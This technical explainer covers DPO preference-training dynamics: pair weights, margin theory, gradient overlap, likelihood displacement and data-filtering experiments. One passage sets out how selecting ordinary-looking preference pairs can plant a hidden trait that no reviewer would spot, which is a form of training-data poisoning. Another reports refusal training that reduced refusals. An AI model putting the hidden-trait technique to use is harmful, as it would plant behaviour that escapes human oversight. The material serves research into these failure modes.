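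Answer length might do the same in preference data. If annotators prefer longer answers to essay questions and shorter ones to factual questions, the pairs with extreme differences in length would have large gradients in opposite directions. This is only an analogy, since Rosenfeld and Risteski worked mostly with image classifiers trained from scratch and sorted the groups by eye. The swings depend on steps large enough to overshoot. With a very small learning rate, the swings did not appear, and the model kept increasing its use of the opposing features. Preference tuning normally uses small learning rates, so its opposing groups may balance each other without much swinging.

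A group of examples can dominate individual steps without determining where training ends up, because movement back and forth along one line mostly cancels out. Rosenfeld and Risteski found some evidence that progress in other directions continues more or less independently of this movement.

### Batches, clipping and Adam

Averaging gradients over a batch shrinks whatever is peculiar to single pairs. In a batch of 64, unrelated unit vectors average to a length of about one eighth, while parallel ones average to 1. A small group of pairs whose gradients point the same way therefore still affects the average. If 5% of pairs are hard, a batch of 64 contains about three, and only one batch in 27 contains none. If one pair in 1,000 is hard, 94% of batches contain none, but a lone hard pair has 39% of the weight in its batch, based on the earlier snapshot's weights of 0.73 for a hard pair and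 0.018 for an easy one. Rosenfeld and Risteski note that larger batches may not weaken opposing signals, because these signals are consistent features of the data and not random noise.

Training code also commonly clips gradients. The usual method scales down the batch's average gradient if its length exceeds a limit. This keeps the direction of the step, but over many steps it reduces the influence of batches with unusually long gradients, which may be the batches with the most hard pairs. Clipping each parameter's gradient separately changes the direction of the step. With a limit of 1, a gradient of (10, 1) becomes (1, 1), and its angle from the first axis increases from about 6 degrees to 45.

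Adam and AdamW also change the direction of the update, because they scale each parameter's step separately. Parameters with small but steady gradients move about as far as those with large ones. Hard pairs may therefore have more effect than you would expect from the summed gradient if they mainly affect parameters that the easy pairs hardly change.

To test their account of Adam, Rosenfeld and Risteski built a simpler optimizer. It takes a fixed step for any parameter whose gradient exceeds a threshold and an ordinary step for the others. It matched Adam on two image classifiers, with only 10% to 25% of the parameters above the threshold at each step. For GPT-2, the share was around 50% early in training and then gradually fell.

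### A worked example with two directions

Suppose a model has two adjustable numbers, v = (a, b), which both start at zero. The number a might control how long the model's answers are, and b how accurate they are about dates. There are 100 pairs, and each pair's margin is v·d. In the 95 easy pairs, the chosen answer is just the longer one, so d = (1, 0). In the 5 hard pairs, it is shorter but gets the dates right, so d = (−1, 1).

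All weights are one half at the first step, so the weighted sum is

0.5 · [95 · (1, 0) + 5 · (−1, 1)] = (45, 2.5)

This step points about 3 degrees away from the easy pairs' axis. The easy pairs' margin is a and the hard pairs' margin is b − a, so the step raises the easy pairs' margin and pushes the hard pairs' margin below zero. In this example, the hard pairs become hard because training on the majority lowers their margin. Their weights then rise while the easy pairs' weights fall.

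The table follows plain gradient descent, in which each step equals the average of the weighted vectors. Angles are measured from the easy pairs' axis.

| Steps taken | Easy margin | Hard margin | Direction of the next step | Direction of the total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3° | none yet |
| 1 | 0.45 | −0.43 | 5° | 3° |
| 10 | 1.98 | −1.62 | 30° | 10° |
| 50 | 2.96 | −0.98 | 74° | 34° |
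| 100 | 3.38 | 0.09 | 73° | 46° |
| 1,000 | 5.70 | 3.10 | 65° | 57° |
| 1,000,000 | 12.67 | 10.13 | 63° | 61° |

After 50 steps, the next step points 74 degrees from the easy axis, mostly along b, which only the hard pairs train. The total change since the start is only 34 degrees from the easy axis, so it is still closer to that axis than to b. The model's behaviour depends on the total change, so estimating the hard pairs' influence from the gradient late in training can greatly exaggerate it.

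The hard pairs always have less than half of the total weight in this run, with about 44% at step 50. The update still turns sharply toward b because the two groups pull in opposite directions along a, and the hard pairs cancel most of the easy pairs' pull there.

In the long run, v tends toward the direction (1, 2), about 63 degrees from the easy axis, however many pairs of each kind there are. With 50 of each, the first step would have pointed along b, at 90 degrees, but the limit would have been the same. At v = (1, 2), both kinds of pair have a margin of 1, so they are equally hard and both groups determine the limit.

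Adam's first step would move every parameter by about the same amount, so it would be close to (1, 1), at 45 degrees, and the hard pairs' margins would stay at zero instead of falling. But this assumes that each direction in the example is a single parameter, which is unlikely in a real model.

### The maximum-margin theorem

The limit in the example follows from a theorem that Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. It applies to a linear model, in which each example's margin is v·d for a fixed vector d. The data must be linearly separable, which means that some v gives every example a positive margin. The loss must fall smoothly toward zero with an exponential tail, as the logistic loss does. Training must use plain gradient descent with a small enough fixed step size and no penalty on the size of v. After t steps,

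v(t) = w · log t + remainder

where w is the shortest vector for which w·d is at least 1 on every example. The remainder stays bounded for almost all datasets and never grows faster than log log t, so the direction of v tends to the direction of w. This is the maximum-margin direction. Among all vectors of a given length, the one in this direction makes the smallest margin as large as possible. The starting point doesn't affect the limit.

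Only the examples with the smallest margins, the support vectors, determine w. An example's weight shrinks exponentially at large margins, so an example with a margin of 20 has 22,000 times less weight than one with a margin of 10, and the ratio keeps growing as the margins grow. Later steps therefore come almost entirely from the support vectors, and because v grows without limit, their sum eventually outweighs all the earlier steps.

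The direction converges much more slowly than the loss. After t steps, its distance from the limit has shrunk in proportion to 1/log t for almost all datasets, while the loss has shrunk in proportion to 1/t. After a million steps in the worked example, the average loss is about five millionths, but the direction of the total change is still more than 2 degrees from its limit.

With enough training, wrong labels can determine nearly the whole direction. Suppose the 5 hard pairs are mislabelled versions of the easy ones, distinguished only by a faint feature, so that d = (−1, 0.1). The limit is then (1, 20), which is 87 degrees from the easy axis, and most of the final direction serves to memorise five wrong labels. After 100 steps, however, the total change is only about 9 degrees from that axis. The hard pairs' margins do not become positive until nearly 10,000 steps, compared with about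 95 in the original example. The wrong labels would therefore have little effect on the direction of a run that stops early, even though their weights are very high throughout.

Sasaki and Sato extend the theorem to DPO by replacing the language model with a linear approximation around its starting point, which keeps each pair's d fixed. DPO then becomes logistic regression on these vectors, and the direction it learns approaches a combination of the support pairs' vectors. They also show that the number of support pairs is at most λ/γ², where γ is the smallest margin of any pair along the unit vector in the maximum-margin direction, and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products between the pairs' vectors. With 100 pairs, the bound was 14 for GPT-2 Small and 11 for GPT-2 Medium.

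In this linear approximation, the total change since the start is the sum of each pair's accumulated weight times its vector d, which is why accumulated weights are worth measuring. But for the models with seven and eight billion parameters, Sasaki and Sato recorded how the weights accumulated but not how the vectors combined. If the most heavily weighted pairs had vectors that were short or pointed in unrelated directions, their share of the total change could have been much smaller than their share of the weight.

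The theorem doesn't cover losses with a finite target margin, such as IPO and the hinge loss, because v stops growing under them.

### One epoch of a large model

Separability is probably the easiest of the theorem's conditions for a large model to meet. With billions of parameters and about 61,000 pairs, some direction will almost certainly give every pair a positive margin in the linear approximation, even if many labels are wrong. The exception is a pair that appears twice with opposite labels.

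Assuming fixed vectors is a bigger problem, because a language model is not linear and each pair's d changes during training. Soudry and colleagues prove a version of the result for deep networks only when training changes a single layer, the units stop switching on and off, and the loss goes to zero. Sasaki and Sato acknowledge that the linear approximation may not hold throughout DPO training.

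The optimizer also affects the direction. On a small two-dimensional dataset, Soudry and colleagues found that gradient descent approached the maximum-margin direction with or without momentum. Adam also classified every training example correctly, but had not reached that direction after two million epochs.

Training may also be too short. The theorem describes what happens after every margin has become large, and one epoch over 61,000 pairs in batches of 128 takes only about 480 steps, which may not be enough to get there. Sasaki and Sato's measurements fit this, since the accumulated weights were still nearly equal after the first epoch. But a run on 61,000 pairs has many more steps per epoch than their runs on 1,000, so its weights may spread out further in one epoch.

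Such a run resembles the early part of the worked example more than the limit. How far the total change turns toward the hard pairs before training stops depends on beta, the learning rate, the number of steps and how distinctive the hard pairs' vectors are.

Soudry and colleagues also trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs. Between epoch 50 and the end, its validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but its validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18. Larger parameters make the classifier more confident in its remaining mistakes, which raises the loss even as the number of mistakes falls. In preference training, the DPO loss on held-out pairs could rise for the same reason while the model ranks more of the pairs correctly.

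### Why fixed weights fade

The maximum-margin direction depends on where the examples are, not on how many copies of each there are, so importance weighting, which multiplies some examples' losses by a fixed factor, should make no difference after enough training. Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested this in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 images of each, with weights that favoured one class by up to 256 to 1. The weights had a large effect early in training, but after 1,000 epochs the share of test images classified as dogs no longer clearly depended on them. On average, 82% of the models trained with different weights agreed on a test image's label, about the same as the 78% agreement among models that differed only in their random starting point.

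They found the same with text when they fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, to recognise paraphrases. Fine-tuning BERT usually takes three or four epochs, but with the more extreme weights, the share of sentence pairs it classified as paraphrases took more than 100 epochs to settle. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later formally explained the fading in terms of margins and the implicit bias of gradient descent.

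The worked example shows why the effect is large at first and fades later. If the loss on the hard pairs is 256 times as large, their weights fall sooner, and in the long run their margin ends up higher by log 256, or about 5.5. That difference is large when margins are around 2 or 3, but negligible if they keep growing indefinitely. Preference tuning usually lasts one to three epochs, so importance weights should still matter there. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) similarly concludes from this work that, when training steps are limited, the weights affect generalization by changing the margin and by balancing the training data against the target distribution.

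In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, preserved some of the weights' effect. They attribute this to the penalty stopping the parameters from growing to the point where support vectors dominate the loss. DPO's beta doesn't provide the same protection for a pair that always has the same label.

Removing examples had a lasting effect, but down-weighting them did not. When Byrd and Lipton left out part of one class, the networks assigned more test images to the other class, and reweighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance. In the worked example, dividing the loss on the 5 hard pairs by 1,000 leaves the limit at 63 degrees, though the model takes far longer to approach it. Deleting those pairs moves the limit to zero degrees, along the easy axis.

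## How an update on one pair changes answers to other prompts

Most prompts people send to a finished model were not in its preference data. Whether a few pairs matter to those people depends on how much an update on those pairs changes answers to other prompts. For a single small step, the size of this effect follows from the formula for the step.

### One step and one unseen prompt

Take any prompt x′ outside the data and any possible answer y′ to it, and write u for the gradient of log p(y′|x′). A basic training step on one pair moves the parameters by η · σ(−m) · d, where η is the learning rate, σ(−m) is the pair weight and d is the pair's gradient difference, with beta included. Over a short step, any quantity changes by roughly the inner product of its gradient with the movement, so

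change in log p(y′|x′) ≈ η · σ(−m) · u·d = η · β · σ(−m) · (u·g − u·g′)

where g and g′ are the gradients of the chosen and rejected answers' log-probabilities. The unseen answer gains probability if its gradient overlaps more with the chosen answer's gradient than with the rejected one's. The error in this approximation shrinks with the square of η. For a batch, the effects of the separate pairs average. Under Adam, u has to overlap with the rescaled step instead.

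A pair therefore needs overlap as well as weight to affect an unseen answer. If u is at right angles to d, the step doesn't change the answer, however hard the pair is. In the earlier snapshot with beta at 0.1, the hard pairs had about twice the total weight of the easy ones, so the easy pairs change an answer more when their inner products with u average more than about twice those of the hard pairs. Whether they do may vary from prompt to prompt, so no single number describes the hard pairs' share of the influence on a model's behaviour.

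### What overlap means in a language model

The last layer gives the clearest picture. There, the gradient of a token's log-probability combines the internal vector h with an error vector, which has one minus the token's probability in its own place and minus the probability of each other token in the remaining places. The inner product of two such gradients is

(h · h′) × (error · error′)

Suppose the same word comes next in two contexts and had a probability of 0.1 in each, with the remaining probability spread thinly over many other words. The inner product of the two error vectors is then about 0.81. If the next words differ, and each had a probability of 0.1 in both contexts, the inner product is about −0.18. Training on a word in one context therefore raises its probability in similar contexts and slightly lowers the probabilities of competing words there.

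The overlap between two answers is the sum of these products over every token of one and every token of the other. Shared wording adds more to the overlap when the internal vectors are also similar, which depends on topic, format, language and whatever else the model represents at that point. Earlier layers add their own inner products, so two texts with no words in common can still overlap if they rely on the same internal features, such as features that mark a request as dangerous.

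In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) write the effect of a training step on the model's output for another input as a product of three factors: a term that converts changes in the model's raw token scores (logits) into changes in log-probability, a matrix that measures how similarly the model processes the two inputs, and the error on the trained example. Their example is a small network that reads handwritten digits. A step on an image of a 4 also raises the probability of "4" for images of a 9, because the two digits look alike, but it hardly affects predictions for images that look different.

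Extending the analysis from one step to a whole training run requires assuming that the relative influence of one example on the others stays fairly stable. This was checked in both digit and language models, but it is still an assumption about a model that changes throughout training.

Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples from each of two preference datasets, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback. They tracked the log-probabilities of several kinds of answer to 500 of the training prompts. During SFT on the chosen answers, rephrasings of those answers became slightly more likely at first and later less likely, while scrambled versions became less likely from the start. For a given prompt, the chosen answer to a different training prompt kept becoming more likely. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is how SFT can strengthen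 one kind of hallucination, in which a model answers one question with facts from another.

Style seems to account for much of the overlap. Training on one answer written by ChatGPT raised the probability of other ChatGPT answers, even when they differed in meaning. But most of these measurements used new answers to prompts from the training set. When Ren and Sutherland repeated the SFT measurements with prompts from the test set, the increase was generally smaller.

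### The squeezing effect

Preference training also lowers the probability of rejected answers, so the probability of other outputs must rise. Ren and Sutherland found that most of the lost probability can go to whatever output was already most likely. They call this the squeezing effect.

Suppose a model chooses between three one-token answers with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and a training step lowers the probability of the third. The gradient of the third answer's log-probability with respect to the three logits is (−0.70, −0.25, 0.95). A unit step in the opposite direction adds 0.70 to the first logit and 0.25 to the second, and subtracts 0.95 from the third. The new probabilities are about 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. The first answer gains about 0.11, and more of that comes from the second answer than from the third, although only the third was rejected.

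The effect depends on the rejected answer being unlikely. If the same step lowers the probability of the first answer instead, the probabilities become about 0.58, 0.36 and 0.06, and both other answers become more likely. Ren and Sutherland argue that this is one reason preference training works better on answers sampled from the model itself. Answers written by other models or by people are more often unlikely under the model being trained.

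Their DPO runs fit this account. Nearly every answer they tracked lost probability, including the chosen ones, and rephrasings of rejected answers fell faster than rephrasings of chosen ones, as the one-step formula predicts. The exception was a sequence made by taking the model's most likely token at each position, given the preceding words of the chosen answer. Its average log-probability rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs. Such a sequence need not be a good answer, and a model that puts this much more probability on its top tokens may start to repeat itself. These changes may be much smaller in an ordinary run, which usually makes a single pass over the data rather than eight passes over 5,000 pairs.

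Ren and Sutherland also tried a remedy: including the rejected answers in the SFT stage, so that they are no longer improbable when DPO starts lowering their probability. Before DPO, the resulting model was slightly worse than one with ordinary SFT, winning 47% of comparisons. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as judge and 60% with Claude. After six epochs, the figures were 67% and 54%.

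### Why squeezing alone cannot lower the chosen answer

The three-answer example includes only one answer from the pair. When both answers are one token long, the model predicts them from the same distribution, because they follow the same prompt. The gradient of each answer's log-probability with respect to the logits is a vector with 1 at that answer's position and 0 elsewhere, minus the vector of probabilities. Subtracting the rejected answer's gradient from the chosen answer's cancels the probabilities, so the step raises the chosen logit, lowers the rejected logit by the same amount and leaves the other logits unchanged.

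If the second answer in the example is chosen and the third is rejected, a unit step changes the three probabilities to 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. The chosen answer's probability nearly doubles, while the most likely answer becomes less likely. When the logits are free parameters, an update on a pair of one-token answers can never lower the chosen answer's probability.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) prove this for a model that trains only its last layer. They conclude that squeezing doesn't fully explain likelihood displacement, in which the chosen answer's probability falls while the margin grows. Ren and Sutherland accept that the two pushes cancel when the contexts are identical, but argue that squeezing still dominates when the contexts are dissimilar. In longer answers, the contexts differ after the first word that the two answers don't share. So displacement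 needs either longer answers or trainable features that several tokens share.

### Gradient entanglement

The one-step formula also applies to the pair's own two answers. Putting the chosen answer's gradient g in place of u, and then the rejected answer's gradient g′, gives

change in log p(chosen|x) ≈ η · β · σ(−m) · (‖g‖² − g·g′)

change in log p(rejected|x) ≈ η · β · σ(−m) · (g·g′ − ‖g′‖²)

*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* derives these two lines and uses them to sort every DPO step into three cases. If g·g′ is smaller than both squared lengths, the chosen answer gains probability and the rejected one loses it. If g·g′ lies between them, both answers lose probability when the rejected gradient is longer, and both gain when the chosen gradient is longer. The margin grows in every case because the difference between the two lines is proportional to ‖g − g′‖², so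 the three cases can't be distinguished by the DPO loss.

Suppose g has a length of 1, g′ has a length of 2 and the cosine between them is 0.6. Then g·g′ is 1.2, so the chosen answer's log-probability falls in proportion to 0.2 and the rejected one's in proportion to 2.8. At a cosine of 0.4, the chosen answer's log-probability would rise. In general, it falls when the cosine exceeds ‖g‖/‖g′‖, the ratio of the two lengths, so displacement requires the gradients to point in similar directions and the rejected one to be longer. According to *A Common Pitfall*, the rejected gradient is often longer. In its runs on a summarisation dataset, both log-probabilities drifted down for Llama-3 8B and up for Mistral 7B. A rise in both can be worse than a fall in both if the rejected answers are dangerous.

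The threshold depends on the loss. SimPO averages log-probabilities per token, so the chosen answer becomes less likely only if g·g′ exceeds ‖g‖² times the ratio of the rejected answer's length to the chosen answer's. If the rejected answer were twice as long as the chosen one, the threshold in the example would be 2 instead of 1, and the chosen answer would become more likely even at a cosine of 0.6.

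### How "No" can turn into "Yes"

Displacement can occur even when each response in a pair is a single token, if training can change the internal vector h as well as the last layer. Each token has a vector in the last layer, and its logit is the inner product of that vector with h. Training the model to prefer one token over another moves h in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the other token's vector. This also raises the logit of every other token whose vector points in a similar direction.

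In an invented example, each word has a vector of two numbers, the first for negation and the second for everyday, casual wording. "No" is (1, 1), "Never" is (1.5, 0) and "Yes" is (−1, 1). In the preference pair, "No" is chosen and "Never" is rejected, so h moves along (−0.5, 1), away from negation and toward casual wording. Each step of (−0.5, 1) adds 0.5 to the logit of "No" and 1.5 to the logit of "Yes".

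| Unit steps taken | No (chosen) | Never (rejected) | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.002 | 0.56 |

The margin grows at every step. The part the two negative words share cancels in the comparison, and the remaining difference happens to favour "Yes".

Razin and colleagues found the same thing in real models. After a short SFT stage, they ran DPO on a single prompt that asked whether the model would make a certain statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" over "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "Maybe", "No" or "Never" gained in some runs. For Gemma-2B, they also split the difference between the token vectors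 for "No" and "Never" into a part along the "No" vector, which had a length of 0.16, and a part at right angles to it, which had a length of 3.14.

These drops are less lasting than they look, because Razin and colleagues report the largest fall between any two steps of a 100-step run. In the OLMo runs, "Yes" had gained 0.40 after 5 steps, but by step 25 nearly all the probability had moved to "no" and "No" with a space in front, which mean the same as the chosen token. In the Llama runs, "Sure" had recovered by the end. The opposite answer can therefore take over during training, but in these cases the change did not last.

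### Finding the pairs that cause displacement

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a score called CHES, short for centered hidden embedding similarity. Add up the internal vectors from which the model predicts each token of the chosen answer, and call the sum S. Do the same for the rejected answer and call that sum S′. The score is then

CHES = S·S′ − ‖S‖²

A high CHES score predicts that the chosen answer will lose probability. The formula has the same form as the entanglement condition but uses sums of internal vectors instead of gradients, so it takes only one pass through the data. The exact expression multiplies each inner product by a coefficient that may be negative, and CHES simplifies this by setting every coefficient to one. Razin and colleagues found that on average at least 69% of the coefficients were positive.

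Researchers tested the CHES score on UltraFeedback by training models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the CHES ranking. Chosen answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in groups with low scores. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, barely predicted these changes.

The raw CHES score depends partly on length. Nearly all the inner products between internal vectors are positive (over 99% for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback), so a longer rejected answer adds more positive terms to the score. High-scoring pairs often had longer rejected answers. Razin and colleagues therefore used a length-adjusted version to filter data.

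A pair with a high CHES score need not be hard in the sense of having a small margin. At the first step, when all pair weights are equal, differences in displacement come only from the answers' gradients. Later, pairs with high CHES scores may also have small margins, because similar answers tend to have a small gradient difference and so keep a high weight. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, attribute DPO's poor results on pairs with small score gaps to displacement, and train on those pairs with SFT instead. But the score gap is an even less reliable guide to displacement than the margin, because a judge can give equal ratings to two answers that the model represents quite differently.

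### Training to refuse, and refusing less

In their most worrying experiment, Razin and colleagues tried to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most dangerous requests, refuse more of them. Each model wrote two answers to each of about 435 unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred to non-refusals. A reward model broke ties, which were common because both answers were refusals for more than 70% of prompts.

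One epoch of DPO cut the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The rates fell by similar amounts on about 65 held-out prompts, so the change carried over to requests outside the training data. The data contained no pairs in which a harmful answer was preferred to a refusal, apart from any errors by the judge. The drop is still consistent with the one-step formula, because a refusal to a new request overlaps with both refusals in a pair and becomes less likely if it overlaps more with the rejected one.

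The length-adjusted CHES score ranked pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals above pairs with one of each. Razin and colleagues then trained only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, and refusal rates rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates dropped again when more were kept. Adding an SFT term also prevented the drop but raised refusal rates less.

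Five percent of this training set is fewer than 20 pairs, so the filtered run was also much shorter. That alone would limit the damage, but it wouldn't explain why refusals increased. The learning rate may also have contributed to the size of the original drop, since Razin and colleagues chose the largest rate at which training remained stable. In a run on clearer pairs, with refusals and non-refusals written by a variety of models and labelled by people, the chosen answers also became more likely and refusal rates did not fall, though this run used a lower learning rate.

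DPO has improved models on many general tasks, so Razin and colleagues think the probability lost through displacement often goes to answers that are just as good. The refusal data are an unfavourable case because many pairs contain two answers of the same kind, and the main alternative to refusing is to comply.

### What work since 2024 has added

The experiments by Ren and Sutherland, by Razin and colleagues and in *A Common Pitfall* all date from 2024 and used models of at most eight billion parameters. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the formula to GRPO and defines a per-token score that can identify harmful tokens before the update. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses the formula to study over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests. To estimate how training on one prompt affects another, it uses only the first token of the answer, where the simple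 version of the formula holds.

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) applies the same analysis to models that read images as well as text, and attributes squeezing mainly to easy rejected answers. The loss on a pair with such an answer is already small, but the pair's weight often doesn't shrink enough to suppress the gradient from the rejected side. If that holds for text-only models too, some of the unwanted change on other answers comes from easy pairs, and a method that addresses only hard pairs would miss it.

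*GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct use of gradient overlap. A rejected answer usually contains much that is fine, such as correct intermediate sums, and DPO penalises all of it. The new method takes the gradient of each rejected token and computes its inner product with the gradient of the chosen answer, and with the average gradient of all chosen answers in the dataset. The higher the larger inner product is, the less the loss penalises the token. In tests on a seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model trained on about 209,000 pairs, the method beat DPO by an average of 0.97 points across 11 benchmarks. When beta was lowered, DPO got much worse, while the new method kept improving.

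This supports the idea that overlap between chosen and rejected answers is harmful, although a gain of about one point is modest. The token weights in *GAW-PO* range only from 0.27 to 0.73, so the method also roughly halves the overall push against rejected answers, and that alone could explain some of the gain.

### Traits that no pair displays

The one-step formula also implies that many pairs, each overlapping very slightly with some trait, can together teach a model that trait, even though a person reading the pairs would find no sign of it. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026) describes how to do this by selecting a subset of ordinary preference pairs. The selection relies on a near-linear property of language models' log-probabilities.

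Take an invented trait, a fondness for owls, and suppose that a system prompt s (an instruction placed before the user's prompt) can produce it. The linear property says that the log-probability of an answer is roughly an inner product of two vectors, one that depends only on the system prompt and one that depends only on the user's prompt and the answer:

log p(y|s, x) ≈ a(s) · b(x, y)

If a(0) is the vector without a system prompt, adding the owl instruction changes the log-probability of every answer y to every prompt x by δ · b(x, y), where δ = a(s) − a(0) is the same for all prompts and answers. The instruction therefore slightly changes the log-probability of an answer about tax law, as it does for an answer about birds.

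This makes it possible to score any pair for its hidden lean toward owls. The score is how much the instruction raises the log-probability of the chosen answer minus how much it raises that of the rejected one. Under the linear approximation, this equals δ · [b(x, chosen) − b(x, rejected)]. The method then keeps only the highest-scoring pairs, none of which has to mention an owl.

Now train the model on these pairs with no system prompt, and suppose for simplicity that training changes only a(0). The gradient of log p(y|x) is then b(x, y), and the one-step formula becomes

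change in log p(y′|x′) ≈ η · β · σ(−m) · b(x′, y′) · [b(x, chosen) − b(x, rejected)]

Every selected pair moves a(0) slightly along δ, and therefore toward the vector that the owl instruction would have produced. Suppose 1,000 pairs have difference vectors of length 1, each with a cosine of only 0.05 to δ (an angle of about 87 degrees) and otherwise unrelated. Their sum has a length of 50 along δ and about 32 at right angles to it, so it points only 32 degrees away from δ. In the full dataset, pairs with a negative cosine to δ may cancel this drift, but the selection leaves them out.

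The argument's weak point is its assumption that the pairs are otherwise unrelated. If the selected pairs also share a preference for short answers, the model will learn that too, perhaps more strongly. The linear property is also only approximate, and a real training run changes far more than one vector. The algebra shows how a hidden trait can arise, but experiments are needed to measure how strong it is in a given model.

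This mechanism doesn't require hard pairs. The trait emerges because the selected pairs' directions agree slightly, even while all the pairs have equal weight. A filter that removes pairs with small or negative margins could miss such a subset, and so could a person reading the pairs one at a time.

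## Experiments that train on hard pairs, easy pairs or both

The most direct way to learn how hard pairs affect a model's behaviour is to train one model with them and another without them. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026, and their recommendations conflict. Their experiments change which pairs are in the data, so a difference in the results could come from the pairs' weights, the directions of their gradients or their content.

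Most of the scores come from AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 prompts. A judge model compares the trained model's answer to each prompt with an answer from GPT-4 Turbo, and the win rate is the percentage of comparisons the trained model wins. Judges tend to prefer longer answers, so the benchmark also has a length-controlled win rate, which corrects for this preference.

### Dropping the pairs with high held-out loss

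Gao and colleagues ranked pairs by validation loss, the loss under models that did not train on the pair. They trained four SFT models of seven to nine billion parameters in three ways: on all the pairs in random order (ordinary DPO), on all the pairs sorted from easy to hard, and on only the easiest pairs in random order. The easiest pairs were 60% of Argilla-dpo-mix-7k or 50% of UltraFeedback. Each run lasted one epoch with beta at 0.01. They tuned the learning rate for ordinary DPO and reused it for the other two methods, which if anything favours ordinary DPO.

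In the sorted runs, performance dropped once training reached the hard pairs. Models trained only on easy pairs did not show this drop. On UltraFeedback, training on the hard pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4%, as judged by the reward model ArmoRM.

Gao and colleagues' method, Selective DPO, trains on the easiest half of UltraFeedback, in order from easy to hard. With AlpacaEval 2's usual judge, the raw win rate rose from 12.5% under DPO to 28.9% for Mistral-7B, and from 15.5% to 25.3% for Llama-3-8B. These are the "9–16%" gains in the paper's abstract. The length-controlled gains were smaller: 12.0 and 6.7 points. The DPO scores come from the earlier SimPO paper, whereas Gao and colleagues tried five learning rates for Selective DPO. Their runs with a shared learning rate are therefore the fairer test.

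However, the selection lowered Mistral's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to 14.5%, compared with 30.4% after ordinary DPO and 40.7% before any preference training. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the removal of many pairs involving mathematics and to the model often writing correct answers in a conversational form that the scoring missed. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%, so at least some of the pairs just past the cutoff were useful.

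### Do hard pairs exceed the model's capacity?

According to Gao and colleagues, hard pairs do harm because they are too difficult for the model to learn. They tested other explanations on Mistral-7B. Changing the learning rate didn't prevent the drop in the sorted runs. Neither did mixing randomly chosen pairs into every batch, which should have helped if the model was forgetting the easy pairs.

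They also flipped the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs, and the drop remained. This rules out most of those labels being wrong, but a smaller share still could be. If a quarter were wrong, flipping every label in the group would raise that share to 75%. A more selective test on UltraFeedback flipped only the labels that conflicted with scores from ArmoRM, a reward model, and this raised the length-controlled win rate by just 0.3 points for Mistral and 0.9 for Llama. That is better evidence against mislabelling as the main cause, although a reward model can share the biases of the judge that produced the labels.

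Evidence for the capacity explanation comes from comparing models of different sizes. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes on Argilla's pairs, sorted from easy to hard, and fitted a parabola to the scores to find where performance peaked. The peak came after 64% of the data for the model with 3 billion parameters, 71% for 7 billion and 81% for 14 billion. The trend is clear, but it rests on one model family and about 7,000 pairs. Larger models may also cope better with wrong labels, which would produce the same trend even if no pair were too difficult to learn.

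Deng and colleagues report similar results. When they trained on a selected tenth of the data instead of all of it, the length-controlled win rate rose by 6.5 points for Qwen 2.5 7B but by only 0.2 for the 14B version. The larger model therefore seems to have lost less by training on everything. The gap between the models was smaller on the raw win rate, which rose by 5.5 points for the 7B model and 2.9 for the 14B.

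### Unequal weights may not be the cause

The larger weights that DPO gives to hard pairs may not explain the harm, because with beta at 0.01 the weights need not become very unequal. A pair at a margin of 0.4, which Gao and colleagues use as their threshold for a learned pair, has a weight of 0.40, while a pair at −0.4 has a weight of 0.60. If half the pairs were at each margin, the hard half would have 60% of the total weight instead of 50%. This is a modest increase, and the harm could equally arise because there are so many hard pairs and they teach something unhelpful.

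However, a small beta doesn't guarantee equal weights. Deng and colleagues describe a run with Mistral-7B at the same beta in which the log-probability of chosen answers fell from −400 to −1,400 and that of rejected answers from −600 to −4,600. This gives a log-ratio difference of about 3,000 and a margin of about 30, so the weight is practically zero. The run was unusual because it made two passes over 6,000 pairs with large gaps, and the model sometimes produced repeated or chaotic text afterwards. Gao and colleagues trained for one epoch and do not report the pair weights, so the weights in their runs could have spread further than one would expect from the 0.4 threshold.

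### Training on the tenth with the smallest gaps

Qi and colleagues instead train models on the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins, which they call implicit reward gaps. They compute these margins with a separate Llama 3 model that has already had several rounds of preference training. Their four datasets are UltraFeedback, two other synthetic datasets called Skywork and RLHFlow, and SHP, which contains 385,000 human preferences.

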